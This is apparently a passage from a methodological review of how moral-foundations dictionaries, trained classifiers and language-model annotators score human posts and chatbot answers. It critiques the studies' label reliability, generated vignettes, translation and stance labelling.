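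Individual items can also make a foundation score misleading. One Purity item describes a gay man who offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink, although the team tried to avoid references to particular social groups. A model might rate this "not at all wrong" because its developers trained it not to disparage gay people, which would lower its Purity score for a reason that has little to do with disgust. Researchers would miss this if they looked only at foundation averages and not at the model's answers to each item.

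### Items written by language models

The original set has 32 items for Care and 16 or 17 for each of the other foundations. These are enough for a survey but very few for training a probe or estimating a direction from activations with thousands of dimensions, so researchers have started asking language models to write more.

Yu and colleagues used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to expand the vignettes for the five original foundations and social norms to between 216 and 242 per category, or 1,325 in total. The original set has 115 vignettes in these categories, so if the expanded set includes them all, gpt-5-mini wrote about 91% of it.

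Each category had its own prompt. The emotional harm prompt specified single sentences of under 25 words, in the style of the originals, about "generic actors" such as a man or a girl. It excluded physical harm, threats, family, close friends and people in authority, and required ten everyday settings with 12 items each. One of the resulting sentences describes a girl who smirks when a stranger on a train drops their phone.

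*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses pairs of sentences instead. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 candidate pairs from handwritten examples. Each pair has a sentence about one foundation and a neutral sentence on the same topic, with similar length and structure. Automated checks removed duplicates, pairs whose sentences differed greatly in length, and pairs whose neutral sentence contained moral keywords. A language model also judged the quality of the neutral sentences. That left 240 pairs, 40 for each of six foundations including Liberty.

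A neutral twin is a better control than a social-norm item because it can keep the same people and setting and change only the moral part. Reblitz-Richardson also had Claude write 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. These supply the mixed cases that the original vignettes exclude. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would prolong the patient's agony for hours.

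#### Published items in the training data

The 2015 paper prints every vignette next to its intended foundation, the raters' choices and its mean wrongness rating. If a model's training data included the paper, a close match between its ratings and the human averages could come from memory.

Newly written items solve this for the models in these two studies, which all predate the models that wrote the items. The solution is temporary because Yu and colleagues have released their data, and later models may train on it. The new items can also resemble the old ones. In the original set, a woman comments aloud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans. In a generated item, a woman mutters that a passenger's clothes look ridiculous.

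A direct test of memorization would compare a model's agreement with human ratings on the published vignettes and on new ones of similar difficulty. A sharp drop on the new vignettes would suggest that memorization had raised agreement on the published ones. The test requires human ratings for the new vignettes, but few have them so far.

#### Shared style

When a model generates 200 items from one prompt, they can repeat the same few situations. The five generated examples that Yu and colleagues print for emotional harm all show someone mocking or insulting a stranger in public. The human-written items also include a husband who complains loudly about his wife's cooking and a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman.

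Habits that differ between categories can distort comparisons, and separate prompts with separate lists of exclusions make such habits likely. A habit that runs through every category does little damage, because it cancels out in the comparison. Yu and colleagues checked for two obvious differences, length and emotional tone, using VADER to measure tone from −1 to +1.

| Category | Items | Mean words | Mean tone |
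|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 242 | 14.1 | −0.07 |
| Fairness | 217 | 12.9 | +0.04 |
| Loyalty | 216 | 14.7 | +0.21 |
| Authority | 217 | 13.0 | −0.19 |
| Purity | 217 | 12.6 | −0.03 |
| Social norm | 216 | 11.9 | +0.01 |

Loyalty items average 2.8 words more than social-norm items, although the paper describes the lengths as comparable. Lengths vary little within each category, so if they are roughly normally distributed, a random Loyalty item is longer than a random social-norm item about 88% of the time. Counting words could therefore distinguish the two quite well, without any understanding of the text. The original vignettes were limited to 14 to 17 words, which made this much harder.

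Yu and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion from the figures for tone, that negative tone alone can't be what distinguishes moral items from the rest, because not all the foundations are more negative than the social norms. Tone could still help to distinguish Loyalty, the most positive category, from Authority, the most negative. Loyalty is probably so positive because the disloyal people in its vignettes tend to be cheering for the other side.

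#### One model's idea of a foundation

If the Loyalty items that gpt-5-mini wrote reflect a stereotype, a study that uses them will test other models for that stereotype. The other models may well share it, because language models learn from much of the same text. Their agreement would then reveal little about loyalty as people understand it.

Yu and colleagues had human experts review all the generated items for clarity and for whether they fitted their category. They also surveyed 39 people, mainly PhD students in computer science and psychology, who rated the wrongness of original and generated items on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 3.45 and the generated items 3.31. The difference was not statistically significant, and in a further test it fell within the limits the team had set for treating the two as equivalent.

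Survey participants rated the generated items about as wrong as the originals on average, but nobody asked them which foundation each item violated, so the survey doesn't show that the items violate the intended ones. An item written to violate Loyalty would have passed even if readers took it as cheating. There were also only 850 ratings for some 1,200 generated items, whereas each original had about 30. The expert review is the only check on the labels, and experts who know the intended category may see it more easily than ordinary readers would.

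Two studies also checked their directions against human-written text. Yu and colleagues tested directions computed from the expanded set on Reddit comments that people had labelled. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions from the Claude-written pairs with directions from 30 of the original vignettes. The two sets of directions were only slightly similar, with cosines of .07 to .21 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

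Some of that mismatch must be noise, since each foundation had only five vignettes. Some may come from how Reblitz-Richardson chose them, which was to take the five that raters had classified most consistently. According to the published figures, four of the five for Care are about cruelty to animals, and the five for Purity include the wave pool vignette, which failed the factor analysis. Drawing from the recommended 90 and including some vignettes from each kind of Care would have made the comparison fairer.

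The most informative check would be to ask ordinary readers why each generated act is wrong, as Clifford and colleagues did with their own vignettes. Collecting 30 answers for each of the 1,210 items would take about 2,400 people, with each person answering for 15 items. A random sample of 100 items would need 200 people and would show roughly what share of the generated set could have passed the 2015 test.

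## Classifiers trained on the corpora and language models as annotators

To label texts outside an annotated corpus, researchers can train a classifier on the corpus to reproduce the annotators' choices, or describe the moral foundations to a general-purpose language model and ask which ones a text expresses. Several studies have found that trained classifiers match the human labels better than language models do. Some conclude that language models are bad at recognising moral content, which is doubtful because the human labels are themselves unreliable.

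### Three trained classifiers

Mformer is a set of five classifiers, one for each foundation. Each was built from RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model that encodes text but doesn't generate it. The model computes a vector of 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each text, and a small added network turns that vector into a score between 0 and 1. Both the model and the added network were trained on nine tenths of 87,135 labelled texts, and the rest were kept for testing. The texts were tweets, Reddit comments and sentences from the news articles that readers had highlighted for the eMFD. The labels followed the "any annotator" rule.

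*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* reports results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random text with the label than to one without it, so random guessing scores .5. Unlike F1, AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off or on how rare the label is. Mformer scored .83 to .85 on the test texts, compared with .51 to .59 for a method like DDR. It did best on tweets, with .91 for Authority, and worst on news sentences, with .71 to .75.

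A good AUC means that Mformer ranks texts in roughly the right order. A researcher still has to choose a cut-off to count how many texts express a foundation. In one analysis, the Mformer team assigned each foundation to the 20% of posts that scored highest for it, which makes all five foundations equally common by construction.

The team also repeated an earlier study of r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In the earlier study, which used MFD 2.0, every foundation except Fairness appeared prominent in posts about family and marriage. When the team used Mformer instead, only Loyalty appeared prominent in those posts.

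Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, in *MoralBERT*, trained a separate BERT classifier for each virtue and vice, and added Liberty and its vice, oppression. They used tweets, Reddit comments and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination, and accepted a label if at least half of the annotators had chosen it. The Reddit annotators chose a foundation without separating virtue from vice, so the team used VADER, a program that measures only tone, to classify about 4,600 Reddit labels as virtue or vice.

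One version of MoralBERT has a second output that predicts whether a text came from Twitter, Reddit or Facebook. Training pushes the rest of the network to make that prediction harder, so the classifier relies less on language patterns specific to one site. This version averaged an F1 of .48 on held-out texts from all three sites, compared with .31 for GPT-4 without examples and .26 for MoralStrength.

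MoralBERT's lead over GPT-4 disappeared when Preniqi and colleagues trained it on Twitter and Reddit and tested it on Facebook. GPT-4 averaged .25, and the two versions of MoralBERT averaged .22 and .24. All three scores are poor. Giving every label to every post would average about .16. On betrayal, it would score .05, the same as plain MoralBERT and just below GPT-4's .06.

*Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) introduces CHARM, the newest of the three. CHARM adapts Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than BERT, using 30% of Mformer's training texts and a set of tweets in which annotators had also highlighted the words behind each label. It also takes as input each text's scores from the eMACD, the dictionary based on morality as cooperation. Without those scores, its F1 on the Moral Foundations Vignettes fell from .67 to .50.

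Fu and Rizoiu compared it with the two older classifiers and with two methods that need no training on the corpora. One is a plain prompt to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the other is MoVA, a more elaborate prompting method. The table gives their F1 scores.

| System | Trained on moral labels? | Twitter | Reddit | News | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | yes | .72 | .72 | .55 | .67 |
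| Mformer | yes | .77 | .66 | .53 | .52 |
| MoralBERT | yes | .56 | .49 | .33 | .32 |
| MoVA | no | .57 | .48 | .37 | .69 |
| Qwen | no | .47 | .40 | .26 | .79 |

The paper gives CHARM's largest in-domain gain in AUC as 15.3% in one place and 29.5% in another. Both figures match comparisons with Mformer. The 15.3% gain is on news sentences, and the 29.5% gain is on the tweets with highlighted words, which CHARM was trained on and Mformer was not.

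### Moving between Twitter and Reddit

*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* tests how well BERT classifiers trained on either the Reddit or the Twitter corpus work on the other. The team cut the Twitter data down to the Reddit corpus's label counts to make the comparison fair. In this table of F1 scores, each heading gives the training corpus first and the test corpus second.

| Foundation | Twitter, Twitter | Reddit, Twitter | Reddit, Reddit | Twitter, Reddit |
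|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .75 | .53 | .62 | .43 |
| Fairness | .82 | .35 | .58 Equality, .37 Proportionality | .34 |
| Loyalty | .58 | .38 | .45 | .32 |
| Authority | .65 | .38 | .40 | .31 |
| Purity | .54 | .28 | .51 | .34 |

Fairness goes from the easiest foundation to one of the hardest, partly because the corpora use different labels. The Reddit corpus has no Fairness label, so the team trained one classifier for Equality and another for Proportionality, and counted a tweet as Fairness if either one marked it. Of the tweets they marked, 76% were Fairness tweets, but they found only 23% of all the Fairness tweets. The Proportionality classifier is weak even on Reddit. The Twitter corpus also pairs Fairness with cheating, which the Reddit definitions list under Loyalty, so neither classifier was likely to learn to detect cheating.

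In the other direction, the Twitter classifier's single Fairness prediction is used for both Reddit labels, Equality and Proportionality. If it correctly marks a comment about equal pay, that counts as a true positive for Equality and a false positive for Proportionality. If no comment had both labels, a classifier that marked every Equality and Proportionality comment on Reddit and nothing else would still score only about .73 for Equality and .60 for Proportionality.

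The mismatch explains only part of the Fairness loss, because scores drop for every foundation when a classifier trained on Reddit is applied to Twitter. Compared with training on Twitter itself, the score falls by .47 for Fairness and by .20 to .27 for the other four foundations. Roughly half of the Fairness loss would therefore be expected even without the mismatch.

A second study supports this estimate. Skórski and Landowska merged Equality and Proportionality before training DeBERTa, a newer variant of BERT, and used "any annotator" labels. Their Fairness classifier scored .78 on tweets after training on Twitter and .63 after training on Reddit. That loss of .15 is within the range for the other foundations, .08 to .16. The scores aren't comparable with the BERT ones, because more tweets carry each label under the "any annotator" rule, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. But within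 each study, Fairness differs from the other foundations only when the labels don't match.

### The words behind a prediction

Classifiers also behave differently from one topic to another on the same site. *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tomea, a method for finding which words a classifier relies on in each of the Twitter corpus's seven topics. Tomea removes different combinations of words from a tweet and measures how much the prediction changes. It then adds up each word's effect across all the tweets on a topic and reports how many standard deviations that total is above the average word's.

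| Word | Label | First topic | Second topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| equality | Fairness, virtue | All Lives Matter, 21.9 | Black Lives Matter, 27.7 |
| treason | Loyalty, vice | All Lives Matter, 2.6 | Black Lives Matter, 24.6 |
| brotherhood | Purity, virtue | All Lives Matter, 26.9 | Black Lives Matter, 8.3 |
| embarrassing | Purity, vice | Hurricane Sandy, −0.1 | Baltimore, 27.2 |

"Equality" works the same way on both sides of the policing debate. "Brotherhood" is a strange clue to Purity because the word refers to group ties. The classifier also learned from only 81 examples of Purity's virtue in the All Lives Matter tweets. The Baltimore set has just 28 tweets with Purity's vice, so the result for "embarrassing" could depend on a few tweets.

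Liscio and colleagues interpret such differences as differences in moral language, but some may be differences in word frequency. Tomea adds up a word's effects, so a word that appears in ten times as many tweets gets a much higher total even if it has the same effect in each one. Only 40 All Lives Matter tweets carry the label for Loyalty's vice, compared with 169 for Black Lives Matter, so "treason" may have appeared less often in the All Lives Matter tweets. An average effect per appearance would help separate differences in frequency from differences in moral language.

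The team also used the word scores to calculate a distance between topics. The greater the distance, the worse a classifier for one topic did on the other, with a correlation of −.79. Researchers could use this distance to estimate in advance whether an existing classifier will work, which could save some labelling. But each classifier had trained on the other six topics before specialising in its own, so the tests partly measured how much it retained from that earlier training. The relationship also reversed for the Baltimore and hate speech classifiers. On the hate speech tweets, no classifier from another topic scored above .13.

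A chatbot's answers resemble none of the seven topics, so anyone who applies these classifiers to them needs to test the classifiers on a labelled sample of the answers first.

### Asking a language model for the labels

*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, by giving them a description of the task and no examples. The best F1 scores were .41 for Care and .17 for Purity. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt barely helped. Training Llama on the corpus raised the scores to .54 and .31, but BERT, with about 110 million parameters, still scored higher, at .62 and .51. The paper concludes that this kind of task still requires human-labelled data.

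*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (July 2025) tested stronger models on both corpora. Skórski and Landowska gave Claude and GPT models a simple prompt, then a longer one that urged them to report every foundation present. The models missed many texts that annotators had marked, especially for Loyalty and Purity, which Skórski and Landowska attribute to "fundamental limitations in LLMs' moral reasoning capabilities".

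The paper's own figures suggest a less dramatic explanation. These are F1 scores on the Twitter corpus:

| Foundation | DeBERTa trained on Twitter | DeBERTa trained on Reddit | Claude Sonnet 3.7, simple prompt | Claude Sonnet 3.7, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .787 | .703 | .661 | .675 |
| Fairness | .780 | .630 | .685 | .683 |
| Loyalty | .700 | .536 | .398 | .513 |
| Authority | .742 | .603 | .516 | .592 |
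| Purity | .671 | .509 | .407 | .502 |
| Average | .736 | .596 | .533 | .593 |

On tweets, Claude with the longer prompt did as well as a classifier trained on thousands of labelled Reddit comments. Only the classifier trained on tweets labelled by the same annotators did clearly better. On Reddit comments, Claude with the simple prompt averaged .467, compared with .490 for the classifier trained on Twitter and .584 for the one trained on Reddit. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from having seen how a particular group of students labels a particular set of texts.

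The comparison may also favour DeBERTa. Its recall and its share of missed texts should add up to 1, but the reported figures don't, so the researchers must have used different cut-offs for different measures. If they chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the test texts, DeBERTa had an advantage over the prompted models, which simply list foundations and so have no cut-off to adjust.

How often a model misses moral content also depends on the prompt. On Reddit, the longer prompt cut the share of moral comments in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 detected no moral content from 18% to 2%. But it also raised the share of false positives among comments where no annotator had marked a foundation from 37% to 79%, and F1 hardly changed.

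*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to four languages. It used 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese from existing hate speech collections. Annotators gave each moral tweet up to three of the ten virtue and vice labels and highlighted the words that justified them. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B were then given the same task. Both were much better at recognising hate speech, with F1 scores up to .836, than at naming the moral label. Their scores for moral labels stayed below .35 in 19 of 24 tests, even though a prediction counted as correct if it matched any of the human labels. The other five tests were all in Italian, where the highest score was .440.

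Trager and colleagues link the low scores in Persian and Portuguese to the difficulty of underrepresented languages. But Llama scored higher in Persian than in English with all three kinds of prompt. The design also can't separate the effect of the language from that of the annotator, because English, Italian and Persian had one annotator each. A high score in Italian might mean that the models process Italian well, or that the Italian annotator's interpretation of the tweets happened to match the models' labels.

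Two annotators labeled the Portuguese data, and their kappas were all above .60, far higher than in the Twitter corpus. The models still scored only .23 to .32 on the Portuguese data. This is the best evidence in the dataset that the models differ from trained readers, although the annotators reached those kappas after a round of discussing their disagreements, and the models were not part of that discussion.

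### Weak models or unstable labels

A language model's score against human labels should be compared with a human annotator's score against the same labels. In the earlier example, each annotator caught 80% of Purity texts and wrongly marked 5% of the rest. Under the "any annotator" rule, three of them gave about 160 of 1,000 texts a Purity label, though only 20 concerned Purity. A fourth, equally accurate annotator would mark 65 texts, about 23 of them among the 160. Scored against the three annotators' labels, the fourth would have an F1 of .20 and miss 86% of the texts labeled Purity.

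Skórski and Landowska found that language models missed between 58% and 90% of positive cases and took this as a sign of systematic under-detection. Real annotators don't make independent errors, so we can't use the example to estimate how a person would have scored on the data in that study. But it shows that a model can miss that many cases without being worse at the task than the people who made the labels.

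A fairer evaluation would treat the model as one more annotator. A Bayesian version estimates each annotator's error rates along with the probability that each text expresses the foundation, instead of fixing the labels by vote beforehand. Suppose the error rates above are known and 2% of texts concern Purity. By Bayes' rule, a text that one of three annotators marked has about a 1% chance of concerning Purity. With two marks the chance is 52%, and with three it is 99%. The "any annotator" rule treats all three cases alike. Under the Bayesian method, failing to mark the texts with one mark would barely lower a language model's score, while failing to mark those with three would lower it a lot.

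The method assumes that annotators' errors are unrelated, so if three liberal students all overlook the same religious allusion, it will rate the allusion as absent with high confidence. It also assumes that each text has a right answer, but the tweet celebrating the arrest of six police officers may have only different readings by different people.

The vignettes offer another way to check whether language models recognise the foundations, because raters have confirmed which foundation each item violates. In the comparison by Fu and Rizoiu, Qwen came last on Twitter, Reddit and news but first on the vignettes, with an F1 of .79. MoVA, the other untrained method, had the highest AUC on the vignettes at .96, compared with .81 for Mformer. If language models couldn't recognise the foundations, they should have failed on the vignettes too. Some of their success may come from memorised answers,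 and vignettes are clear cases by design, so a model could do well on them and still misread a sarcastic tweet.

On balance, the low scores reflect the labels more than the models. Models without training on a corpus do about as well as classifiers trained on another corpus, and they do best where readers agree. The weakest result is for small models on Reddit, where Llama scored below BERT even after some training. The models compared all date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much more capable. But greater capability won't bring an F1 close to 1 as long as a careful human reader would also fall far short of it.

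Whether a trained classifier or a language model is the better choice for labeling new text depends on how closely the text resembles the corpora. For tweets about American politics, a trained classifier is inexpensive and probably better. For other text, a strong language model with a tested prompt is at least as good a starting point.

### Translating the corpora into Polish

Both corpora are in English, and labelling a new one takes months. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) tried a cheaper alternative, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 posts from the two corpora into Polish for about 200 dollars. Each translation kept the labels of its English original.

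To test whether the moral content had survived translation, Skórski turned every post into a vector with LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in different languages. Skórski then trained a simple classifier to predict the labels, once from the English vectors and once from the Polish ones. For every foundation, AUC was only slightly lower with the Polish vectors.

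| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .850 | .843 | .845 | .835 |
| Fairness | .776 | .771 | .843 | .830 |
| Loyalty | .785 | .775 | .806 | .792 |
| Authority | .801 | .785 | .837 | .818 |
| Purity | .766 | .765 | .813 | .802 |

The English classifier scored only .51 to .60 on the hate speech tweets. Translation had little room to lower scores that were already so low, so the small gap on these tweets is not evidence that the translation worked.

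Elsewhere, the translations keep most of what a classifier needs to recover the American students' labels. No Polish readers labelled the data, so the results don't show whether they would choose the same labels. Skórski attributes the larger gap for Authority to differences in how Poles express it. But the posts are by users of English-language forums and the labels are by Americans, so Polish ideas about authority could have entered the data only through the translation. An error in the translation or a weakness in LaBSE is a simpler explanation.

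In a second check, Claude Sonnet rated about 200 translations from each part of the corpora and found no problem in 94.6% of them. Sonnet is from the same family as the model that translated the posts, so it may well miss errors that both models tend to make. One translation made a neutral phrase about sleeping with someone much coarser, and a Polish reader might see Purity in that version but not in the original. Skórski suggests having native speakers relabel a few hundred posts, which would show how often translation changes the labels.

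### From what people write to what they share

Classifiers also let researchers study whether people pass on messages that fit their own moral outlook. Fu and Rizoiu applied CHARM to tweets about COVID-19 from March and April 2020. They kept the 10% of tweets with the strongest moral content, averaged each user's scores into a profile, and counted a user as endorsing anyone they had retweeted more than five times.

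Users tended to retweet people with similar profiles. The correlation between the scores of the retweeter and the person retweeted was highest for Loyalty (.46) and lowest for Purity (.27). If a user's profile includes their retweets, some of this similarity is automatic, because the same tweet counts for both people. Shared interests could also add to it, since two people who tweet mostly about nurses will both score high on Care.

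Fu and Rizoiu also trained a classifier to tell endorsing pairs from other pairs. With all the available information, including how the users had interacted before, it reached an AUC of .92. Without the moral scores it reached .90, so the scores add little to the other information. The author's moral profile alone reached an AUC of .84, and the retweeter's alone reached .72. The researchers conclude that endorsement depends more on how the author frames a message than on the outlook of the person sharing it. The author's scores could also reflect something else, such as which accounts were popular that spring.

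All of this depends on CHARM's labels being right for pandemic tweets, which it had not trained on. Three people labelled 100 of them without seeing its predictions. Measured against their majority vote, CHARM's AUC was .84, but its average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs, was only .56. CHARM ranked the tweets fairly well, but the human readers judged that many of the tweets it ranked highly for a foundation didn't express it.

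## Labelling the text that language models write

Researchers who score a language model's output by moral foundation have mostly reused tools made for tweets, Facebook posts and news articles. Model prose differs from these texts in ways that change the scores. It also often takes no side on the question it discusses, and a tool that detects only moral content can't identify this neutrality.

### Moral words and the side an answer takes

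The table gives three invented chatbot answers to a user who asks whether their town should cull the pigeons in the main square. For each answer, it shows the share of its words that appear on MFD 2.0's two Care lists and the side it takes.

| Answer | Care words | Side taken |
|---|---|---|
| "Some residents feel compassion for the pigeons and say a cull would harm them. Others say the pigeons harm cafés. It depends on your priorities." | 12% | neither |
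| "No. Put up netting and leave the pigeons alone." | 0% | against the cull |
| "Yes, cull the pigeons. Any harm is brief." | 12.5% | for the cull |

The first answer has three Care words out of 25, one of which refers to damage to cafés, and it endorses nothing. The second answer scores zero, although it is the only one that would spare the birds.

Even a trained annotator would probably mark the first answer as Care, because it mentions compassion for the birds. That label correctly describes what the text expresses, but not what the model endorses.

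Labelling a stance takes more information than labelling vocabulary. The labeller needs to see the question, know which option goes with which foundation, and decide which option the answer recommends. Answers that recommend nothing also need their own label. Scoring with a dictionary requires only the answer, so it takes much less work, but it would give the first and third answers almost the same score.

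### Arguments under two political identities

One way to avoid the problem is to fix the stance in the prompt. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) gave models a short scenario, a political identity and the opening of a list of arguments that the act was moral or immoral. The model wrote the arguments as a liberal or conservative, in at most 64 tokens (about 50 words). With 3,000 scenarios, two identities and two stances, each model received 12,000 prompts. The models were Meta's OPT-30B and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, all long out of date.

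Simmons scored the arguments with the original MFD, MFD 2.0 and the eMFD, ignoring the difference between virtue and vice. The measure was each foundation's share of the moral language:

*Care share* = (Care score) / (total score for all five foundations)

The effect of identity is the share under the liberal prompt minus the share under the conservative one. The theory predicts a positive effect for Care and Fairness and a negative one for the other three foundations. Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries gave 60 effects, of which 49 went in the predicted direction. The other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point.

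That is less evidence than 49 separate successes would be, because the three dictionaries scored the same arguments and the five shares always add up to 100%. If the liberal prompt raises Care and Fairness by a total of three points, the other three foundations must fall by the same total.

The results for Care and Authority were the most dependable. Simmons tried five wordings of the prompt, and with every wording and every dictionary the models used more Care language when prompted as liberals and more Authority language when prompted as conservatives. The Loyalty result depended on the dictionary. With one of the two older dictionaries, Loyalty scores were higher under the liberal prompt for all five wordings, while the eMFD scores for the same text were lower or the same.

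Simmons calls this behaviour "moral mimicry", but it is less clear what the models were mimicking. Frimer found that liberals and conservatives differ much less in their moral language than the theory predicts, so the models may have reproduced a popular description of the two groups instead of the way their members write. Asking liberals and conservatives to write the same 50-word arguments would help to separate these explanations.

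Yu and colleagues cite Simmons's study as evidence that models adapt their justifications "to a prompter's perceived identity rather than a stable internal framework". This claim goes beyond what the study tested. The prompts told the model whose arguments to write and didn't leave it to guess the user's politics, and word counts can't show whether a model has a stable framework. Simmons is more careful, and attributes moral argument to the models only in the sense that readers may perceive their output as moral argument.

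### Labelling the side that advice takes

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, labelled the stances in models' advice to see whether a model that scores high on a foundation in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire also gives advice that favours it. They gave the questionnaire to 17 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Gemini, and asked them for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas. They excluded one model from the comparison because it followed the instructions too poorly.

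For each dilemma, the researchers specified an action and recorded whether it favoured the foundation. They then gave the dilemma and the advice to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was not among the 17, which labelled the advice as supporting the action, not supporting it or ambiguous. A model's score for a foundation was the share of dilemmas in which its advice favoured that foundation.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Lowest model | Highest model | Gap, in dilemmas |
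|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | .44 | .64 | about 7 |
| Fairness | 43 | .59 | .71 | about 5 |
| Loyalty | 43 | .32 | .46 | about 6 |
| Authority | 60 | .23 | .34 | about 7 |
| Purity | 44 | .39 | .57 | about 8 |

The questionnaire scores had weak positive or negative correlations with these advice scores. Jung and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire doesn't reflect how models behave.

The result is a good reason not to predict a model's advice from its questionnaire score, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. With only 16 models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −.5 to .5. The models also gave very similar advice. On Purity, 14 of the 16 scored between .49 and .57, a difference of three or four dilemmas, so their ranking could easily change with a different set of dilemmas. The questionnaire scores were unstable too. When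 the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the models gave the same answer to only 40% to 72% of the items. Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero.

To check GPT-4o's labels, two of the researchers labelled 100 of the answers by hand. They almost always agreed with each other, and GPT-4o matched them on 88%. Most of its errors were on ambiguous answers, so its labels are probably less accurate for models that hedge more. Hedging also lowers a model's score on every foundation, because an ambiguous answer supports neither side. A model with an Authority score of .25 may therefore have advised defying authority in fewer than three quarters of the dilemmas.

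The hand check covered only which action the advice supported, not whether that action favours the foundation. In one Loyalty dilemma, an employee wonders whether to tell the manager that a colleague is underperforming. The researchers count reporting the colleague as the loyal choice, presumably because it helps the team, but many people would say that keeping quiet is more loyal. In a Care dilemma, a much-loved dog has bitten a child, and the researchers count keeping the dog alive as the choice against Care. If both options express the foundation, a stance label can describe the advice accurately and still provide little information about the foundation.

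### What changes in model prose

Length is the simplest feature of chatbot answers that affects nearly every tool made for people's posts. Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of expressing Loyalty, independently of the others. A one-sentence tweet then has a 5% chance of expressing Loyalty, and a 20-sentence answer has a 64% chance of expressing it at least once. A researcher who gives each text a yes-or-no label would find Loyalty in far more of the long answers than the tweets, even though the rate per sentence is the same.

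Chatbots also tend to list considerations on every side. A model asked about the underperforming colleague might give one bullet point each to friendship, fairness towards the rest of the team and the manager's right to know. A person tweeting about the same situation would more likely argue for one of them. Covering every side spreads the moral words evenly across the five foundations, and according to the theory, conservatives typically draw on all five evenly. A model could therefore appear conservative just because it gives balanced answers.

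Many of the moral words in a model's answer come from the user. If someone asks, "Is it a betrayal to take a job with a competitor?", a polite reply will probably repeat "betrayal", even if only to say that it isn't one. A reply may also report a judgment that the model hasn't made, as in "some colleagues might see this as disloyal". A dictionary counts the moral word in both cases, regardless of whether the model endorses the judgment. Scoring the prompt separately would show how many of the moral words were already in the question.

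*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* provides evidence that a model's style changes scores even when the content stays almost the same. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite human-written texts with neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". The texts included Facebook posts by people who had also taken the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Across all the datasets, 87% of the rewrites scored above .95 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the originals.

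The researchers had trained classifiers on the original posts to predict whether the author scored high or low on each foundation. The average F1 was .640 on the originals and .578 on the rewrites, compared with .521 for random guessing. The rewriting therefore removed about half of the classifiers' advantage over guessing. The classifiers also predicted strong moral concerns more often after a rewrite. The authors and their questionnaire answers hadn't changed, so the models' wording must have caused the shift. These classifiers predict an author's outlook rather than a text's foundation, but rewriting could mislead a classifier trained to label tweets in the same way.

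The study also counted MFD 2.0 words in the posts before and after rewriting. In the original posts, use of words from the Purity lists was related to the author's Purity score, and use of words from the Care lists was related to the author's Loyalty score. Neither relationship was statistically significant in the rewrites. Use of religious words, counted with a different dictionary, was about as closely related to Purity scores in the rewrites (.211) as in the originals (.206).

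Some relationships that the study counts as lost may have barely changed. The correlation between Loyalty and words about friends fell only from .075 to .060. The study reports the second figure as not significant, with a confidence interval from −.005 to .115. That interval is much too wide for about 3,600 texts, a sample in which a correlation of .060 would normally be significant. It is also identical to the interval given for extraversion and pronouns, so it may be a copying error. The drop in the classifiers' accuracy is better evidence that rewriting matters.

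### A different dictionary for each language

Comparing a model's output across languages adds another difficulty, because the dictionary changes along with the text. *One Model, Many Morals* had models reason step by step about moral scenarios in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, with each prompt in the same language as its scenario. The researchers then split the reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, into sentences and averaged the eMFD weights of the words in each sentence.

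The eMFD exists only in English, so its entries were translated by machine. To check the translations, each entry was translated back into English and scored on how close its meaning was to the original. A similarity of 1 would mean that every entry came back with the same meaning.

| Language | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Hindi | .81 |
| Russian | .78 |
| Spanish | .76 |
| Chinese | .74 |
| Arabic | .68 |

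In English and Chinese, the moral scores stayed fairly high through most of the reasoning. In Russian they fell sharply towards the end, and in Hindi they were low throughout. The study presents these patterns as evidence that the strength of moral language depends on the language.

Hindi had the best back-translation and the lowest scores, so badly translated entries probably don't explain its result. The dictionary could still be responsible, because back-translation tests each entry on its own and not how often it matches words in real sentences. Hindi, Russian and Arabic words change form with gender, number or case. If the dictionary has only one form of a word, the program may miss the others. A correct translation can also be too formal for common use, so it translates back perfectly but matches almost nothing.

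The researchers could measure this with the scenarios they already have. Most are translations of one another, so a scenario should get roughly the same score in every language. If the Hindi versions score 20% lower than the English ones on average, a similar gap in the model's reasoning probably comes from the dictionary.

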